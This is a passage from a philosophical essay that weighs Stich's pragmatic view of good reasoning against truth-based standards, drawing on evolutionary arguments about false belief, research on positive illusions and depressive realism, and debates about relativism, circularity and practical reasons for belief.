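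McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, object to a whole family of evolutionary explanations on the grounds that people can act as if something were true without believing it. People look before they cross a road even when they are almost certain it is empty, so we shouldn't infer from their looking that they believe a car is coming. If they had to bet their lives on it, they might well bet that there was no car. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss argued that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because missed opportunities reduced our male ancestors' reproductive success more than rejections did. That may be so, but a man who thinks his chances are poor can also decide to ask.

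Stich's argument is stronger for animals that can't weigh probabilities. For a rat, a crude aversion may be the best method available. But it is hard to say whether the rat has a false belief about what made it ill or no belief at all. Stich conceded that an aversion may not be a belief, but thought selection could just as well produce ways of reasoning that are usually wrong but right when it matters most.

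He also gives an example of a good method in the wrong surroundings. One species of toad learns after a single attempt not to eat a noxious millipede, but will keep swallowing air-gun pellets rolled past it until it is too full to hop. The toad's method of recognising food is generally accurate and useful in a pond without pellets, but is neither when pellets are present.

### Does fitness beat truth?

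The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has drawn the much more radical conclusion that what we see resembles the world no more than the icons on a computer's desktop resemble the circuits inside. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a 2021 paper by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and others, supports this with a theorem about two strategies for choosing between options.

Both strategies receive the same sensory signals and start from the same probabilities. The "Truth" strategy finds the state of the world that most probably caused each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable cause is best for the animal. For each signal, the "Fitness-only" strategy multiplies the value of every possible cause by its probability and adds the results, then picks the signal with the highest total.

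In one example, an animal has to choose between two signals, such as smells. Each might come from any of three foods.

| Food | Value to the animal | Probability given the first smell | Probability given the second smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Fair | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Plain | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The first smell most probably comes from the fair food and the second from the plain food, so Truth chooses the first smell. On average this is worth

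(1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5.

The second smell is worth

(1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6,

because it is more likely to lead to the rich food. Fitness-only chooses this one, and over many generations animals that use it would replace the others.

The arithmetic is right, but "Truth" is a misleading name for the loser. The winner uses accurate probabilities for all three foods. The loser works out the same probabilities but considers only the likeliest food, like someone who doesn't insure a house because it probably won't burn down. No animal in the example gains anything from a false belief. The example shows that it is better to use everything the evidence supports than to act on a single best guess, and Kornblith and Loewer would agree.

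In their general theorem, Prakash and colleagues consider an animal that can receive n different signals. They put the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates at (n − 3)/(n − 1) or more, over all possible ways of assigning values and starting probabilities. That is at least 78% for ten signals and 98% for a hundred. They get these figures by treating the two strategies' favourite signals as if they were paired at random. But both strategies work from the same values and probabilities. If each signal nearly always has the same cause, the best guess about the cause is nearly always right, and the two strategies will usually agree.

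Prakash and colleagues could reply that they described both strategies as inferences about the world only so that they could compare them on equal terms. They hold that perception isn't an inference about the objective world, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Even a desktop icon is useful only because clicking on it reliably opens a particular file.

### One pair of eyes for many jobs

A better argument for Hoffman's view starts from the fact that more of a good thing is often worse. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain it with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water, so that fresh water and very salty water are equally bad for them. If the frog can have only a few sensations, it does best with one for "good for eggs" and another for "bad for eggs",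 and it has no use for telling fresh water from very salty water. In earlier computer simulations with a single goal like this, this kind of perception drove out perception that tracked the actual quantities.

Berke and colleagues then give the frog a second goal, finding fly larvae to eat. The best larvae live in fresh water, so a frog that can't tell fresh water from brine will look in the wrong pools half the time. The frog could manage if its senses changed with its goals, but human senses mostly don't change this way. A stick looks the same to us whether we want to burn it or fight with it. When Berke and colleagues simulated evolution with more and more independent goals and a fixed perceptual system, the difference between useful and accurate perception gradually disappeared.

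In the 2026 preprint *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a general version of this result. Suppose an animal has to use the same sensations for many tasks. In the best system, any two states of the world that the tasks treat differently will produce different sensations, provided that the animal can have enough of them. States whose differences don't matter to any task can share a sensation without making performance worse. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. The proof assumes that each task is to estimate a quantity and that larger errors are disproportionately worse, so it doesn't cover everything that animals do.

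Dalla Riva also reports an objection from 2015 that applies even to a single need. An animal that can sense that its salt level is wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low, doesn't know whether to look for salt or water. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, a 2024 paper on bees and bats, similarly argues that seeing requires an accurate internal model of the surroundings, and that "fitness needs truth" here.

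Even given these results, a creature with more information can do worse at a task than one with less. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, consider a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task of reporting the first digit. A creature that can tell only whether the first digit is 0 or 1 has one bit of information and always answers correctly. Another creature recognises 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10. It has 1.5 bits on average but less information about the first digit, so it is right only 75% of the time. If making a further distinction used no extra resources, it could never worsen either creature's best possible performance.

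In all these models, the useful creature leaves things out rather than getting them wrong. A frog that senses only "good for eggs" is right about the pool, as far as its sensation goes. The models therefore count against trying to represent everything, which few defenders of truth as a standard recommend, but they give little support to the idea that false beliefs are useful.

### The search for useful false beliefs

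McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution has favoured for their own effects. They required the benefit to be systematic, unlike the lucky escape Harry would have had if he had been wrong about his departure time. It also had to come from a real belief rather than a cautious policy, and from the false belief itself. A smoke detector that goes off too easily may be better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves are still a nuisance.

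Most proposed examples of false beliefs that help people leave more surviving descendants fail. One is the delusion of B.X., a musician who was paralysed in a car accident and became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had left him. His psychiatrist thought the delusion protected him from despair. It may have, but B.X. also had severe head injuries, which might explain the delusion, and a belief can comfort someone without increasing the number of their surviving descendants.

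Self-deception may also be useful despite being inaccurate. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for this. In a study by McKay and colleagues, strangers talked briefly and then played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a test of self-deception.

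Religious belief might help by making people behave as if someone were always watching. In one experiment, students who heard that a ghost had been seen in the room were less willing to cheat on a computer task. But nobody asked whether they believed in ghosts. People can shiver at a horror film without thinking they are in danger, so the story may have worked on students who didn't believe it.

*Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a model in which false beliefs help a whole group. Suppose you lose 2 by helping a neighbour, who gains 5. If everyone helps, each person gains 3, and if nobody does, they gain nothing. People who wrongly believe they gain by helping will help, and all of them will be better off. Someone who knew the true payoffs could stop helping and gain 5 instead of 3, at least until the others did the same. The false belief is useful only because the people in the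 model are selfish. Anyone who cared enough about their neighbours would have a reason to help even if they knew the true payoffs.

McKay and Dennett accept only "positive illusions" as candidates for useful false beliefs, meaning unrealistically favourable beliefs about ourselves, our prospects and the people we love. They still think that true beliefs usually help us survive. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) report that their critics were divided. Some doubted that there was any convincing evidence of useful false beliefs, and others thought there were obviously many.

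### Thinking well of oneself

For a pragmatist, the effect of these illusions on how many descendants we have matters only if we value having descendants. Most people value their health and happiness, and there is much more evidence about how the illusions affect those.

People often hold favourable beliefs about their partners and children. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence, warmth and humour. In another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child, and those who thought so tended to be more satisfied as parents. They can't all be right if they mean the same thing by these qualities, but we can't tell from these figures which of them are wrong.

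In 2019 Michael Dufner and three colleagues combined the results of 299 samples, with 126,916 people, to find out whether people who overrate themselves are better off. On average these people were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, across cultures and ages. In studies that followed people over time, overrating oneself also predicted later well-being. People who overrated themselves made a good impression on strangers, but this advantage disappeared with longer acquaintance, and those who exaggerated their competence seemed less warm to others.

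Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and people who like to present themselves favorably may exaggerate both their talents and their happiness. It is also hard to tell whether happiness is linked to overrating oneself or just to rating oneself highly. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate their own reasoning at eight out of ten, but their test scores justify an eight for Ana and a five for Ben. If they are equally happy, Ben's happiness has to do with his high opinion of himself and not with his error, since Ana has the same opinion of herself without the error.

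Sarah Humberg, Dufner and colleagues tested this in 2019 by comparing how 2,823 people rated their own reasoning and vocabulary with how they scored on tests. Most measures of well-being depended mainly on how favourable people's views of themselves were, and much less on whether those views were exaggerated. The results also gave little support to the idea that accurate self-knowledge makes people happier. So people seem to benefit from a good opinion of themselves whether or not it is true, and they need a false one only if the truth is unfavourable. McKay and Dennett reach a similar conclusion on theoretical grounds. They expect evolution to favour certain beliefs regardless of the evidence, rather than false beliefs as such.

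Confidence in our chances can also make us try harder. But someone with a 5% chance of getting each job they apply for has a 40% chance of at least one offer from ten applications. They can work this out and apply for all ten without expecting any particular one to succeed. False confidence is necessary only if it improves the applications or if the person would otherwise be too discouraged to write them.

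The most dramatic claims are about illness. McKay and Dennett describe a study from the late 1980s of men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, when there was no effective treatment. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The researchers allowed for differences in age, symptoms and reported health, but some of the men may have accepted death because they could feel themselves getting worse in ways the researchers hadn't measured. For cancer, Mark Petticrew and colleagues reviewed the research in 2002 and found little consistent evidence that a patient's way of coping, such as a fighting spirit or denial, affects survival.

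Experiments give better evidence of what causes what. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave placebo pills to some of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. They told these patients that the pills contained no medicine, but that such pills often help through the body's own healing processes. After three weeks, 59% of them reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given no pills. The patients knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so the real effect may be smaller. The result is still striking because placebos had seemed the clearest case of a benefit that depends on a false belief.

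### Sadder but wiser?

If illusions keep people happy, depressed people might see things more accurately. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported evidence of this in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, then saw whether a light came on. In some versions, the button had no effect on the light. Students who weren't depressed tended to think it did, especially when they won money, while depressed students were closer to the truth. Psychologists named the effect depressive realism.

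Later studies have found little or no evidence that depressed people judge more accurately than others. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an overall difference of only 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too optimistic on average, though depressed people were less so. In 2022 Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and added a test of overconfidence. They published their plan in advance and found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression were more accurate on either task.

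This removes a well-known reason to think we have to choose between accuracy and happiness. It doesn't show that accuracy makes people happy, and Humberg's results give little reason to think it does.

### Do bad reasoners live worse lives?

Researchers can also ask whether people who reason well get more of what they want. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and two colleagues gave 360 adults from the Pittsburgh area a set of problems. Some problems tested whether people knew how much they knew, and others tested whether their judgements of risk were consistent or whether they would abandon a bad investment. Participants also reported how often they had experienced the results of poor decisions, from returning a rented film unwatched to spending a night in jail.

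People who did better on the problems reported fewer bad results. The correlation was about .3, so test scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in how many bad results people reported. Some connection remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence and social background. But these results don't show that better reasoning caused the better outcomes. A secure and orderly life may make it easier to reason well, and conscientious people may both take more care over a test and avoid bad results such as returning a film unwatched.

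In 2016, Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that people suffer when their beliefs or preferences are incoherent, for example when they break the conjunction rule. They found little to suggest that such people are poorer, less healthy or less happy.

According to a famous argument, incoherence costs people money. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple might pay £1 each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. After three swaps they would have the fruit they started with and £3 less. But in ordinary life few people try to exploit such preferences, and the victim would probably notice. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu took money in a similar way from people with inconsistent preferences between bets, most of whom changed their preferences after losing a few times.

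Arkes and his colleagues therefore have a good case against treating every inconsistency as a practical failure. Their case is weaker as a general defence of incoherent reasoning, since most laboratory studies don't record what happens to the participants afterwards. The harm an inconsistency does also depends on the subject. Judging someone more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller does no harm in casual conversation, but an engineer who makes the same mistake about a chain of failures in a power station may leave out a safety valve.

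### Which beliefs can we afford to get wrong?

Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of people's beliefs and measured how often a false one would have served them better. But the best-supported cases of useful false beliefs concern matters that are hard to check and that we seldom have to act on, such as whether our children are more charming than most. McKay and Dennett think evolution would favour a flattering belief when people are unlikely to run into evidence against it. By contrast, people who are wrong about food, roads or departure times usually find out quickly.

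The same belief can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. McKay and Dennett mention that most people think they drive better than average, including people who have been in hospital after an accident. This belief is harmless enough while they sit at home, but not when they have to decide whether to drive home on an icy road. Hardly anyone keeps a comforting opinion of their driving separate from the one they use to make that decision.

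Lycan's guess has therefore done better than Stich's where beliefs guide action. For beliefs about ourselves and the people we love, Stich is right that accuracy may bring no benefit, but the evidence that people benefit from being wrong is much weaker. Most of it is correlational, so it can't establish that the false belief caused the benefit. The experiments with placebos that patients know are placebos, and with people's beliefs about their own intelligence, don't establish that false beliefs help either, because the helpful belief could be true. Dennett and McKay cite studies in which students got better marks after learning to think of intelligence as something they could develop. In a trial with about 12,000 American teenagers, published by David Yeager and colleagues in 2019, a short online lesson of this kind raised weaker students' grades by about a tenth of a grade point.

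## Is the pragmatic account relativist, circular or not about rationality at all?

Even if accurate beliefs always served people best, some philosophers would still object to judging reasoning by its usefulness. They say that this standard makes good reasoning vary from person to person, that nobody can apply it without arguing in a circle, and that it has nothing to do with rationality.

### Better for whom?

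In the medical test example, on the pragmatic account, Ana should accept treatment after a positive result and Ben should refuse it, because Ana minds a missed illness much more than Ben does. In *Epistemic relativism*, Stich calls an account of good reasoning relativistic if its verdicts depend on facts about the reasoners. On such an account, "Which strategy is better?" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom, like "Which shoe size is better?"

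Stich accepts the relativist label, and a 1991 reply to critics mentions "my epistemological relativism" without apology. But this relativism is milder than it may sound because, as Solomon points out, Stich is not saying that societies construct the norms of reasoning. Even if everyone in a village approved of choosing mushrooms by reading tea leaves, it would still be a bad method for them, because some would eat poisonous mushrooms and die.

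Stich's main defence is that the leading rivals are relativistic too. Goodman's procedure can lead people with different starting points to different rules, and each set of rules would then be justified for the people who hold it. Reliabilism is a more surprising example. Stich imagines two people whom an evil demon starts to feed misleading experiences. One has always reasoned much as we do, and the other in ways we would call mad. The first now forms one false belief after another, while the second may do rather well, because the right conclusions are now ones that we would think it mad to draw from the evidence. A reliabilist therefore has to prefer the sane way of reasoning before the demon arrives and the mad one afterwards.

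Ordinary life has the same effect on a smaller scale. Stich suspects that a method's reliability depends on whether a society has writing, how it organises its experts, and how much science and mathematics it knows. In a village without written records, asking the oldest inhabitant may be the best way to find out how high the river can rise, but in a town with 200 years of flood records, it is better to check those. Stich adds that a successful method can destroy the conditions that made it work. For example, people could once trust a letter on printed headed paper because few swindlers bothered to print any. Once enough people trusted such letters, swindlers could profit by printing their own.

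These examples make it hard to object to all forms of relativism, but they show only that the best method depends on circumstances, which hardly anyone denies. Reliabilists can agree about how to predict floods in a town with good records, whatever its residents want. The pragmatic account gives Ana and Ben different advice even though they take the same test and know the same facts. Reliabilism comes close to this too, because reliabilists have to decide how many correct diagnoses make up for a wrong one. But they all want correct diagnoses, whereas on Stich's account two people may have no goal in common.

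Kornblith doubts that everyone shares a goal that could serve as a common standard, since "some of us are quite strange". When a referee suggested that everyone wants to control nature, he replied that some people sincerely regard that desire as perverse. Stich expects most people to care about health, happiness and their children, so in practice their rankings may often agree, but nothing in his account guarantees it.

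### Does anything go?

Edward Stein, who gave the standard picture its name, objected that on a view like Stich's, what counts as rational could differ from person to person. As Labinaz explains the charge, we would have no independent standard for judging anyone's reasoning and would have to give up telling good reasoning from bad.

This doesn't follow, as we can see if we add to the medical example the perverse rule of treating only people who test negative. Among 1,000 people, 901 healthy people would get a treatment they don't need, and the nine ill people who tested positive would go untreated. If a needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, the total is 901 + 9 × 50 = 1,351 units by Ana's values and 901 + 9 × 5 = 946 by Ben's. Both totals are far higher than for either of the rules they were choosing between, so the perverse rule is terrible for both of them even though they want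 different things.

Labinaz also thinks that Stein goes too far, and cites two philosophers who describe Stich's position better. Michael Bishop says that Stich is a pluralist about many things but has only one method of evaluation, asking what is most likely to bring about the things that someone values for their own sake. Maria Baghramian suggests that the account isn't radically relativistic, because this criterion is the same for everyone. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes ten milligrams of a drug for each kilogram of body weight applies the same standard to every patient, even though the doses differ.

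Labinaz still questions how we can decide which strategy is best when several people face the same problem but want different things. Suppose two parents differ as Ana and Ben do, and their daughter tests positive. Neither can do the arithmetic, so each relies on a rough habit. The mother's habit leads her to think the girl is probably ill, and the father's leads him to think she is probably well. Each habit may be the best available by that parent's values, but the beliefs conflict, and the mother's is wrong, since only 9% of people who test positive are ill.

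Stich accepts that two people can reason as well as possible from the same evidence and still disagree, so good reasoning doesn't guarantee truth. It would be unreasonable to expect any account to provide that guarantee, since evidence can mislead even the best reasoner. But the parents have to make a single decision for their daughter. The pragmatic account can help them see what they disagree about. Once they know about the 9%, the only question left is how to weigh an illness against a treatment, and no further medical research will settle that. Stich might say that the daughter's values are the ones that matter, but she may be too young to have values that bear on this. His account has no method for combining different people's values, which is also a problem for a school that has to choose one way of teaching statistics to 30 children.

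So Labinaz is right that the account doesn't always give a mixed group a single ranking of strategies. But he goes too far in concluding that it can't be used to compare them. It can rank strategies for each person, and sometimes, as with the perverse rule, everyone's rankings agree.

### The cruel reasoner

A cruel person can reason very well by Stich's standard. A poisoner may know exactly which dose will kill without leaving a trace, and the reasoning behind this knowledge serves the poisoner's values perfectly. Reliabilists must also rate this reasoning highly, since the beliefs it produces are true, and the poisoner's rules and judgements may be in reflective equilibrium too. The usual explanation is that the fault lies in what the poisoner wants. David Hume held that reason can't choose our ends for us, and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world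 to the scratching of my finger". Solomon suspects that Stich agrees, because Stich doesn't debate which goals people ought to have.

Cruelty is a greater problem for the pragmatist when false beliefs serve it. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. A planter who believed this could keep thinking well of himself without wondering whether they had good reason to run. Suppose his way of reasoning about such matters served everything he valued. The pragmatist, judging it by the planter's own values, would find nothing wrong with it, whereas someone who judges reasoning by truth would still fault it for producing absurd beliefs on hardly any evidence.

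As with the swindler, Stich can judge the planter's reasoning by the victims' values, which are the ones that matter if we want to know how to prevent such things, so a pragmatist doesn't have to side with the planter. But most of us think the planter also reasoned badly in a way that has nothing to do with who suffered. If he had believed something equally absurd about a disease of turnips, on equally poor evidence, he would have reasoned just as badly. A pragmatist can't say this unless the belief about turnips harmed somebody, which is a weakness of making every verdict depend on someone's values.

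### Using a mind to test itself

We have to use reasoning to find out which reasoning strategy is likely to have the best results. If we are assessing our own way of reasoning, we have to rely on it to do so, and critics object that this is circular.

Stich's definition of better reasoning is not circular if "likely" refers to the real chances. For example, whether a rule of thumb makes people miss more trains doesn't depend on how anyone finds out. Circularity then arises only when we try to discover which strategies meet the definition. The definition itself would be circular if "likely" meant "likely in the opinion of someone who reasons well", because we would already have to know what good reasoning is.

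In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich answers that if circularity is a problem, it isn't only a problem for pragmatists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. Alston argued that we have no other way to show that our most basic sources, such as perception and memory, are reliable. You can check your memory against a diary, but only if you remember that you wrote the entries at the time, or trust somebody else who remembers it. Reliabilists who want to know how often a process gives true beliefs therefore face the same circularity.

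Reflective equilibrium is more deeply circular than pragmatism or reliabilism because Goodman makes the circularity part of the justification itself. Pragmatists and reliabilists face circularity only in checking a strategy, whose results don't depend on the check.

One way to escape would be to trust nothing until we have checked it independently. In his later replies to critics, Stich considers a demand of this kind, which would forbid philosophers to rely on intuitions until someone has calibrated them, as they would an instrument. He thinks the demand would probably undermine large parts of mathematics, even if there is some way to stop it from applying to perception and memory, and that this is reason enough to reject it.

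Everyone argues in a circle, but not every circle is harmless. Using a strategy to evaluate itself supports the strategy only if the result could have been unfavorable. Suppose a shopkeeper forecasts her weekly sales by assuming that things will go on much as before. Over 200 weeks, 180 of her forecasts have been close, so the same assumption leads her to expect about 90% of her future forecasts to be close. She is using the assumption to defend itself. But if only 40 of the forecasts had been close, the assumption would have led her to expect 80% of future ones to fail, and she would have had a reason to look for another method.

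Psychologists have used human reasoning to find faults in human reasoning. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer to the Linda problem but described a little creature in his head that kept jumping up and down and shouting that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller. He could reject that intuition because he also understood the conjunction rule. People can use one part of their thinking to check another without stepping outside their own minds.

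Take a gambler who has lost ten bets by committing the gambler's fallacy. He could conclude that this way of reasoning doesn't work. But if he applies the same reasoning to its own record, he will conclude that it has failed so often that it is bound to succeed soon, and each further loss will make him more confident.

The shopper in Kornblith's toaster example is in the same position. If she asks whether she has the right kind of mind, the answer will be yes no matter how much toast she burns.

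A pragmatist can't argue her out of this, but neither can a reliabilist, because she will also be happiest believing that her mind is reliable. So the charge of circularity doesn't favor truth-based accounts. It does give pragmatists a reason to want a mind that can find its own faults, since anyone who values anything would want to know if their way of thinking was ruining their chances of getting it.

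### World peace for one bad belief

Kornblith also objects that the pragmatic account isn't really about rationality. We can assess the same belief in several ways, for example morally or aesthetically, and each kind of assessment reflects only some of our concerns. It would be odd if the assessment of reasoning reflected all of them, as it does on Stich's account. Kornblith thinks it more natural to say that Stich has abolished this kind of assessment than that he has explained it.

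Kornblith imagines someone who could secure world peace by committing "some epistemic impropriety". Suppose, for example, that a genie will end all wars if a woman called Clara believes that the number of stars in our galaxy is even. She has no evidence either way, so the belief would be unsupported, and yet it would clearly be worth holding. But if good reasoning is whatever has the best results overall, she would commit no impropriety by believing it. Kornblith objects that this makes it contradictory to say that her belief would be epistemically improper but worthwhile.

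Most epistemologists would agree with him that the pragmatic account leaves something out. Rysiew's *Rationality Disputes* (2008) reports the majority view that an assessment is epistemic because of its connection with truth. Rysiew points out that we can't define epistemic rationality as the rationality of beliefs and practical rationality as the rationality of actions, because we can also ask whether a belief helps someone reach goals that have nothing to do with truth. Clara's belief about the stars would serve such goals very well.

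Stich could reply that he assesses strategies, not single beliefs, and that a general habit of believing baseless things in the hope of peace would hardly ever bring peace. This doesn't help, because the genie could instead promise to end all wars if Clara adopts the gambler's fallacy for the rest of her life. By her values, that would be the better strategy, but we still want to say that it is a bad way to reason about dice.

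Selim Berker discussed a similar case for truth-based accounts in 2013. A scientist who doesn't believe in God can get a research grant only by becoming a believer. The research would lead to many true beliefs, but nobody would call the scientist's new belief in God reasonable for that reason. Reliabilists can avoid calling it reasonable by counting only the beliefs that a process itself produces, not those that later result from the grant.

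A pragmatist could draw a similar line by counting only the benefits that people get from acting on what they believe. World peace would then not count, because the genie rewards Clara for having the belief, not for acting on it. But this rule would also exclude the comfort of a flattering opinion of oneself, along with other benefits that don't depend on accuracy. Stich and Kornblith would then have little left to disagree about.

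Stich gives a simpler reply in his 1991 summary: he is discussing what makes one cognitive strategy better than another, and he doesn't need the word "epistemic" for that. He can agree that Clara's belief would have no support, just as he can agree that a sentence is ungrammatical. He can also say, without contradiction, that an unsupported belief is worth having. Whether Clara should care about the lack of support is a further question, and Stich would say that the answer depends on what she values.

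### Evidence that nobody wanted

That reply fails if evidence gives people reasons to believe things regardless of what they value. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that it does. Suppose Clara is looking forward to a detective film and has asked her friends not to tell her how it ends. A friend who has seen it blurts out that the gardener did it. Believing this serves none of her goals and frustrates one of them, but she now has an excellent reason to believe it. Kelly concludes that such reasons can't come from our goals.

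Kelly makes the same point with facts that people don't care about, such as whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He agrees that our goals affect which questions we have reason to investigate, so nobody is obliged to look this up. But anyone who comes across good evidence that Russell was left-handed has a reason to believe it, and two people with the same evidence have the same reason, however different their goals are.

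Kelly denies that Clara's reason comes from a general wish for true beliefs, because people don't usually want to believe every truth and Clara has expressly asked not to learn this one. Kornblith argues that everyone needs true beliefs to get what they want, but that doesn't help much here, because Clara will probably never have to make a decision that depends on what the gardener did.

Instrumentalists think that reasons for belief come from our goals. Adam Leite defended them against Kelly in 2007 by distinguishing what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The friend's remark supports the claim about the gardener whatever Clara wants, but it doesn't follow that she ought to believe it. An instrumentalist can say that whether she ought to believe it depends on her goals. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen added in 2018 that norms for belief mostly permit beliefs rather than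 require them. The evidence permits Clara to believe that the gardener did it, but she breaks no rule if she manages to have no opinion.

This is convincing about having no opinion. If a harmless pill could make Clara forget what her friend said, it would be sensible for her to take it before the film. It is less convincing about having the wrong opinion. If she remembers the remark, has no reason to doubt it, and still insists that the butler did it, she seems to be making a mistake, even if she enjoys the film more as a result. Steglich-Petersen can say that the evidence doesn't permit this belief, but then we have a standard that applies to Clara whether or not it helps her.

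An instrumentalist can also reply that people can't easily respond to evidence of a gas leak while ignoring evidence about films. Clara needs the general habit of believing what the evidence supports, so she has a practical reason to keep it. This explains why she is better off as the kind of person who believes her friend, but not why she has a reason to believe this particular thing, which does her no good. Utilitarians have the same difficulty in defending following a useful rule when breaking it would do more good.

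Christopher Cowie argued against the other side in 2014 that if evidence gives us reasons that have nothing to do with usefulness, it is an embarrassing coincidence that following the evidence is so useful. Kelly's supporters can plausibly reply that evidence is a guide to what is true, and people who know what is true can usually act more successfully. Both sides can accept this explanation, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

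### Can practical benefits be reasons to believe?

Susanna Rinard goes further than most instrumentalists. In *Equal Treatment for Belief* (2019), she argues that we should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?". On her view, if someone could bring about world peace by believing that the number of stars is even, they should believe it, and there is no separate sense in which they shouldn't.

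Rinard's opponents often reply that Clara should get herself to believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but shouldn't believe it. Rinard thinks this treats belief as an exception for no good reason. If somebody should get their finances in order, then they should have them in order. It would be strange to tell them to do this and also that their finances shouldn't be in order. The opponents give Clara the same kind of advice, and she couldn't follow both parts of it.

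The standard objection is that nobody can believe something for the sake of a reward. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even, you may want the money and still be unable to believe it. Nishi Shah argued in 2006 that this limit is part of what belief is. When we ask ourselves whether to believe that it is raining, we can answer only by considering whether it is raining. If something counts as a reason only when a person could act or believe on the basis of it, then the million dollars isn't a reason to believe anything.

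Rinard replied in *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019) that even if we can't believe anything without evidence, it doesn't follow that the evidence is our reason for believing. Someone who flies to Lisbon to see a sick brother needs a ticket, but the ticket isn't why they go. Similarly, a man might look for evidence that he will recover from an operation because confidence would help him through it. If he finds some and comes to believe he will recover, the evidence made the belief possible, but he may have formed it because it would help. This is a good answer to the claim that practical reasons for belief are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are the only reasons for belief.

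David Christensen argued in *The Ineliminability of Epistemic Rationality* (2021) that we need a standard for rational belief separate from usefulness, even to say which actions are rational. Suppose an eccentric pays Clara £10,000 to believe that the ice on a lake will bear her weight, though all her evidence is that it won't. On a purely practical view, it may be rational for her to believe it. If rational actions are those that make sense given rational beliefs, she should then walk across, and she will probably drown. If rational actions depend on the real chances, someone who steps onto thin ice with excellent evidence that it is thick is irrational. To get both cases right, we have to ask what the evidence supports, regardless of the benefits of believing it.

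Stich can deal with the unlucky walker more easily than someone who assesses beliefs one at a time. Trusting the ice after careful measurements is a good strategy if it nearly always works, even though it killed this walker. But Stich can't tell Clara whether to cross unless he uses a better estimate of the ice than the one she was paid to believe. In *Eliminating Epistemic Rationality* (2022), Rinard continues to defend her position and holds that we can do without a special epistemic kind of rationality.

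Others have tried to explain why evidence has authority over people who don't care about truth. Benjamin Kiesewetter used a series of analogies in 2022 to argue that evidence gives us reasons for belief in the same full sense that other considerations give us reasons for action. In *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), Mona Simion appeals to what our minds are for. A heart that doesn't pump blood is malfunctioning, whatever its owner wants, and she thinks the same is true of a mind that fails to take in easily available evidence. This would explain why Clara goes wrong about the gardener. But people care whether their hearts work properly because they want to live, so a pragmatist can still ask why Clara should care about this malfunction if it does no harm.

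In *The Game of Belief* (2020), Barry Maguire and Jack Woods offer a way to keep part of each view. They compare the standards for belief with the standards internal to an activity such as chess. Throwing away your queen is a bad move even if you do it to cheer up a child who keeps losing, but you may still be right to do it. In the same way, Clara's belief about the stars would be bad by the standards of belief, but she would still be right to have it.

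This gives Kornblith the separate verdict he wanted, and it still lets Stich ask when we should follow the standard on which that verdict is based. It also fits the planter, whose reasoning was bad by the standards of belief even before we consider whose lives it ruined. The comparison with chess fails in one respect. People who are tired of chess can stop playing, but anyone who wants to cross a frozen lake needs to know whether the ice will hold.

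## Can truth be kept as the working standard for practical reasons?

Someone can think that reasoning is good only because it is useful and still advise everyone to aim at the truth. Similarly, a doctor who cares only about her patients' health may simply tell them to walk for half an hour a day. The main attempt to combine the two standards is strategic reliabilism, a theory that the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout introduced in their 2005 book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. In 2009 Bishop argued that it would serve people better than Stich's standard, even if Stich is right that truth has no special value.

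### Reliable, cheap and aimed at what matters

Like other reliabilists, Bishop and Trout (2008) start from how often a strategy gives true answers. In *Strategic Reliabilism*, they score a strategy over its "expected range", the problems on which a particular person is likely to use it. A sailor and an office worker may both predict rain by looking at the sky, but they do it in different places and at different times of day, so the same strategy can have a different score for each.

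A good strategy should also be robust. It should apply to many problems, which Bishop and Trout call scope, and work about equally well on the different kinds of problem a person can tell apart beforehand, which they call consistency. Their example is colour vision, which is less reliable in artificial light. Suppose a decorator matches paints correctly 95% of the time in daylight but 70% of the time under shop lights. If 80 of her next 100 jobs are in daylight, she will get 76 + 14 = 90 right. If she trusts her eyes only in daylight, her reliability rises to 95%, but she has no answer for the other 20 jobs. Bishop and Trout give no formula for this trade-off. They point out that exceptions also make a rule harder to use, because people have to check each time whether one applies.

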